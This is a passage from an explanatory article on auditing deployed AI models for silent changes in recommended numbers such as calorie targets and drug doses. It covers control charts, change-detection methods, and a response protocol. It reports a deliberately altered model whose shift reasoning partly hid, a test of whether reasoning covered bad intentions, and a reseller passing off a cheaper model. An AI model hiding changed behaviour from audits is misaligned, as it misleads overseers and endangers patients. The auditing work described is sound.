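| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

In a separate run with the 75% copy, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to cut the change from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots may also have hidden part of the change, though Kaplan is less sure of that result. The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so as far as the test could show, it wasn't a cover for bad intentions.

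One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect. Reasoning also pushed every copy close to a perfect score, which left less room for differences, but that can't account for 30 points.

An auditor should record whether reasoning was on, how long it could run, and what happened to replies that ran out of tokens. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded unfinished replies and asked again, which seems to have hidden some of the change. Where the interface allows it, the auditor should run the fixed cases both with and without reasoning. A shift that appears only without reasoning doesn't harm users who get replies with reasoning, but it would affect them if the developer later shortened the reasoning to save time or money, as Anthropic did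 with Claude Code.

This evidence comes from one small reasoning model that Kaplan deliberately changed. Nobody has shown that reasoning hides drift in calorie targets or drug doses, or that it hides as much drift in larger models.

### A control chart for weekly averages

Comparing two audits leaves out the data from the weeks between them. Factories have long used control charts to track a measurement over time, and the same charts work for a model's weekly average. For example, if the standard error of that average is 20 kcal, a sudden 30 kcal drop in the model's targets is a shift of 1.5 standard errors.

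The simplest chart raises an alarm when a weekly average is more than three standard errors, or 60 kcal, below the baseline. After the fall, each week has a 6.7% chance of falling below that threshold, so the alarm takes about 15 weeks on average. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs on average once every 741 weeks.

A *cumulative-sum* chart is faster because it adds up small shortfalls. For week t, with x as the weekly average:

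S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + baseline − x(t) − allowance)

The total starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. An allowance of 0.5 standard errors is 10 kcal here, and a threshold of 4 is 80 kcal. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, since a week counts only if its average is more than 10 kcal below the baseline. In this invented run, the average shortfall is exactly 30 kcal:

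| Week after the change | Weekly average minus baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 kcal | 10 kcal |
| 2 | −45 kcal | 45 kcal |
| 3 | −10 kcal | 45 kcal |
| 4 | −40 kcal | 75 kcal |
| 5 | −35 kcal | 100 kcal, alarm |

No single week came near the 60 kcal limit. On average, this chart takes about five weeks to detect a 30 kcal fall.

False alarms become more frequent, about one in 340 weeks instead of one in 741. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces them. JMP, which makes statistical software, publishes average waits before an alarm at that threshold for a chart that detects shifts in both directions. With no shift, the average wait is 465 weeks, so a chart that detects only falls would give a false alarm about once in 930 weeks. The table compares the three designs for falls of different sizes.

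| True fall | Three-standard-error limit | Cumulative sum, threshold 4 | Cumulative sum, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 741 weeks | about 340 weeks | about 930 weeks |
| 10 kcal | 161 weeks | 27 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 20 kcal | 44 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 30 kcal | 15 weeks | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 60 kcal | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

The threshold of 5 gives fewer false alarms than the simple limit and detects a fall of 30 kcal much sooner. The simple limit is slightly quicker only for large shifts. An auditor who wants to detect small and large shifts quickly can run both charts and accept a few more false alarms.

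*Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the best allowance as half the shift that the auditor most wants to detect. An allowance of 0.5 is therefore best for a 20 kcal fall, and 0.75 would be slightly better for a 30 kcal fall. To detect rises as well, the auditor runs a second total with the signs reversed, which doubles the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 4, twenty charts, one for each drug in a hospital's dosing tool, would together produce a false alarm about every 17 weeks.

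These waiting times assume that the auditor knows the baseline and the standard error exactly, which SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* warns is unlikely in practice. For example, a baseline from only four weeks has a standard error of 10 kcal. If that baseline is 10 kcal too high, an unchanged model looks as if it has fallen by 10 kcal, and false alarms come about every 27 weeks instead of every 340. A baseline from 20 or more weeks is much safer.

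The standard error should reflect the spread of the weekly averages as well as the spread of runs within a week. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, and repeating a question on one server would miss that variation.

After a reset, the running total can start above zero, which JMP calls a fast initial response. The next alarm then comes sooner if the model's numbers are still too low after a claimed fix. Cumulative sums also work for counts, such as the number of answers each week that exceed a maximum dose. iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, which describes the international standard for these charts, covers both measurements and counts.

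### Cheap alarms that say nothing about direction

Other methods test for any change in the model behind an API, whether or not it affects the calorie numbers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its top candidates for that token. These values vary slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages over two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance produces as big a difference.

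This method can detect a single step of additional training. In practice, it flagged 37 suspected changes among 189 *endpoints* (a model as one provider serves it) in a little over four months. Nobody confirmed what had happened, and two providers replied that they couldn't share details. The method can't tell a new model from new server software. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, returned.

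*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The method uses short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. To find such prompts, the researchers send many candidates three times each and keep those that produce different first tokens. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints.

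Over 23 days, this method flagged lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. One change matched an entry in the provider's public changelog about redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per year | What an alarm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
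| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14, checking hourly | Something changed |
| Tied prompts | Output only | $2.20, checking hourly | Something changed |
| 225 calorie answers a week | Output and reference values | About $585 | Which way the targets moved, and how far |

(The first two costs assume the prices of GPT-4.1, and the third assumes five cents an answer.)

An alarm from one of the cheap methods is a reason to run the calorie cases early, but it doesn't show that any calorie target has moved, let alone in a harmful direction. Targets can also move without setting off an alarm, because a check on the API can't detect a new instruction inside an app.

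Small samples can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and the company took weeks to find them. If a similar fault lowered 16% of calorie targets by 200 kcal, the weekly average would fall by 32 kcal, and the cumulative-sum chart would detect the drop in about five weeks. Three samples of a tied prompt might all come from unaffected servers.

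### What a version name does and doesn't fix

The best-known comparison of a model over time is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts their finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. It adds that this happened without any version change, but that is wrong, because the two versions were explicitly different, as the 2025 paper on log-probability tracking points out. The comparison shows that an update can change results a great deal, but not that a model changed while its version name stayed the same. The fall may also overstate how much the code got worse, because extra text around correct code would stop it from running.

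A dated version name is a better safeguard than a general one, but it doesn't identify the whole system. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent OpenAI the same request 11,600 times for each of six model names between March and May 2026. Each reply carried a label that was supposed to identify the server configuration. Replies from the dated version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 carried 129 different labels, and the most common one appeared only 10% of the time. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly what the labels mean, and a different label doesn't necessarily mean a different answer. OpenAI has also marked the labels as deprecated, so auditors can't rely on them for a long-term record.

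*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a result that reversed under that same version name. Liu had an AI agent try different answer styles while GPT-4o judged which answers were better, and the agent gave more weight to the styles that won. Liu then measured how much the weights learned on one kind of task distorted those for another, with zero meaning no distortion. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu calls an unannounced update to GPT-4o the only plausible explanation.

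The reseller that handled Liu's requests could have swapped the model or failed to pass the requests on. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found a reseller charging the official GPT-5 price for responses that matched GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open model. When Liu repeated the experiment through a different service on 27 June, the distortion was back, at about 1. Liu describes that service as the official API in one place but writes elsewhere that nobody had tried the official API.

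The zeros are suspicious. A value of exactly zero means that two separately trained sets of weights were identical. Because the agent picked styles at random, a judge with new preferences would be unlikely to produce identical weights eight times in a row, but failed requests that left the weights untouched would produce them. In another test, Liu excluded zero scores involving GPT-4o as a data artefact.

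The result changed while the version name stayed the same, but the paper doesn't establish that OpenAI changed the model. Log-probability tracking had found no change in that version between June and December 2025, but that doesn't rule out a change in 2026. Stored replies, a null test in each month and direct requests to OpenAI would probably have shown whether the model had changed.

### What to do after an alarm

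Chishti and colleagues recommend setting thresholds before an update arrives and deciding in advance what to do if a model fails to meet them. Their own small trial shows why the first response should be to repeat the test. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could explain the failure just as well.

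For recommended numbers, the rule could be:

1. If the numbers could injure someone, as with insulin, have a professional check each one, or go back to the standard, until the investigation ends.
2. Run the fixed cases again, with about 35 runs of each. Leave out the answers that set off the alarm, because they are likely to exaggerate the change. If the shift doesn't reappear, record a false alarm and restart the chart.
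3. If it does reappear, run the extraction software on old replies and check which version of the standard supplied the reference values. Then compare the app with the API, and reasoning on with reasoning off.
4. Judge the new bias rather than the size of the change. A move from −100 to −70 kcal is drift, but it brings the targets closer to the standard. Some new departures may also be right for the case, which only a review or a measurement can show.
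5. If the new bias is within the equivalence margin, no group has become worse off and no answer breaks a hard limit, record the date and collect a new baseline. Otherwise, return to the earlier version or settings if they are still available, or to the professional standard if they aren't, until the model passes a full audit on new cases.
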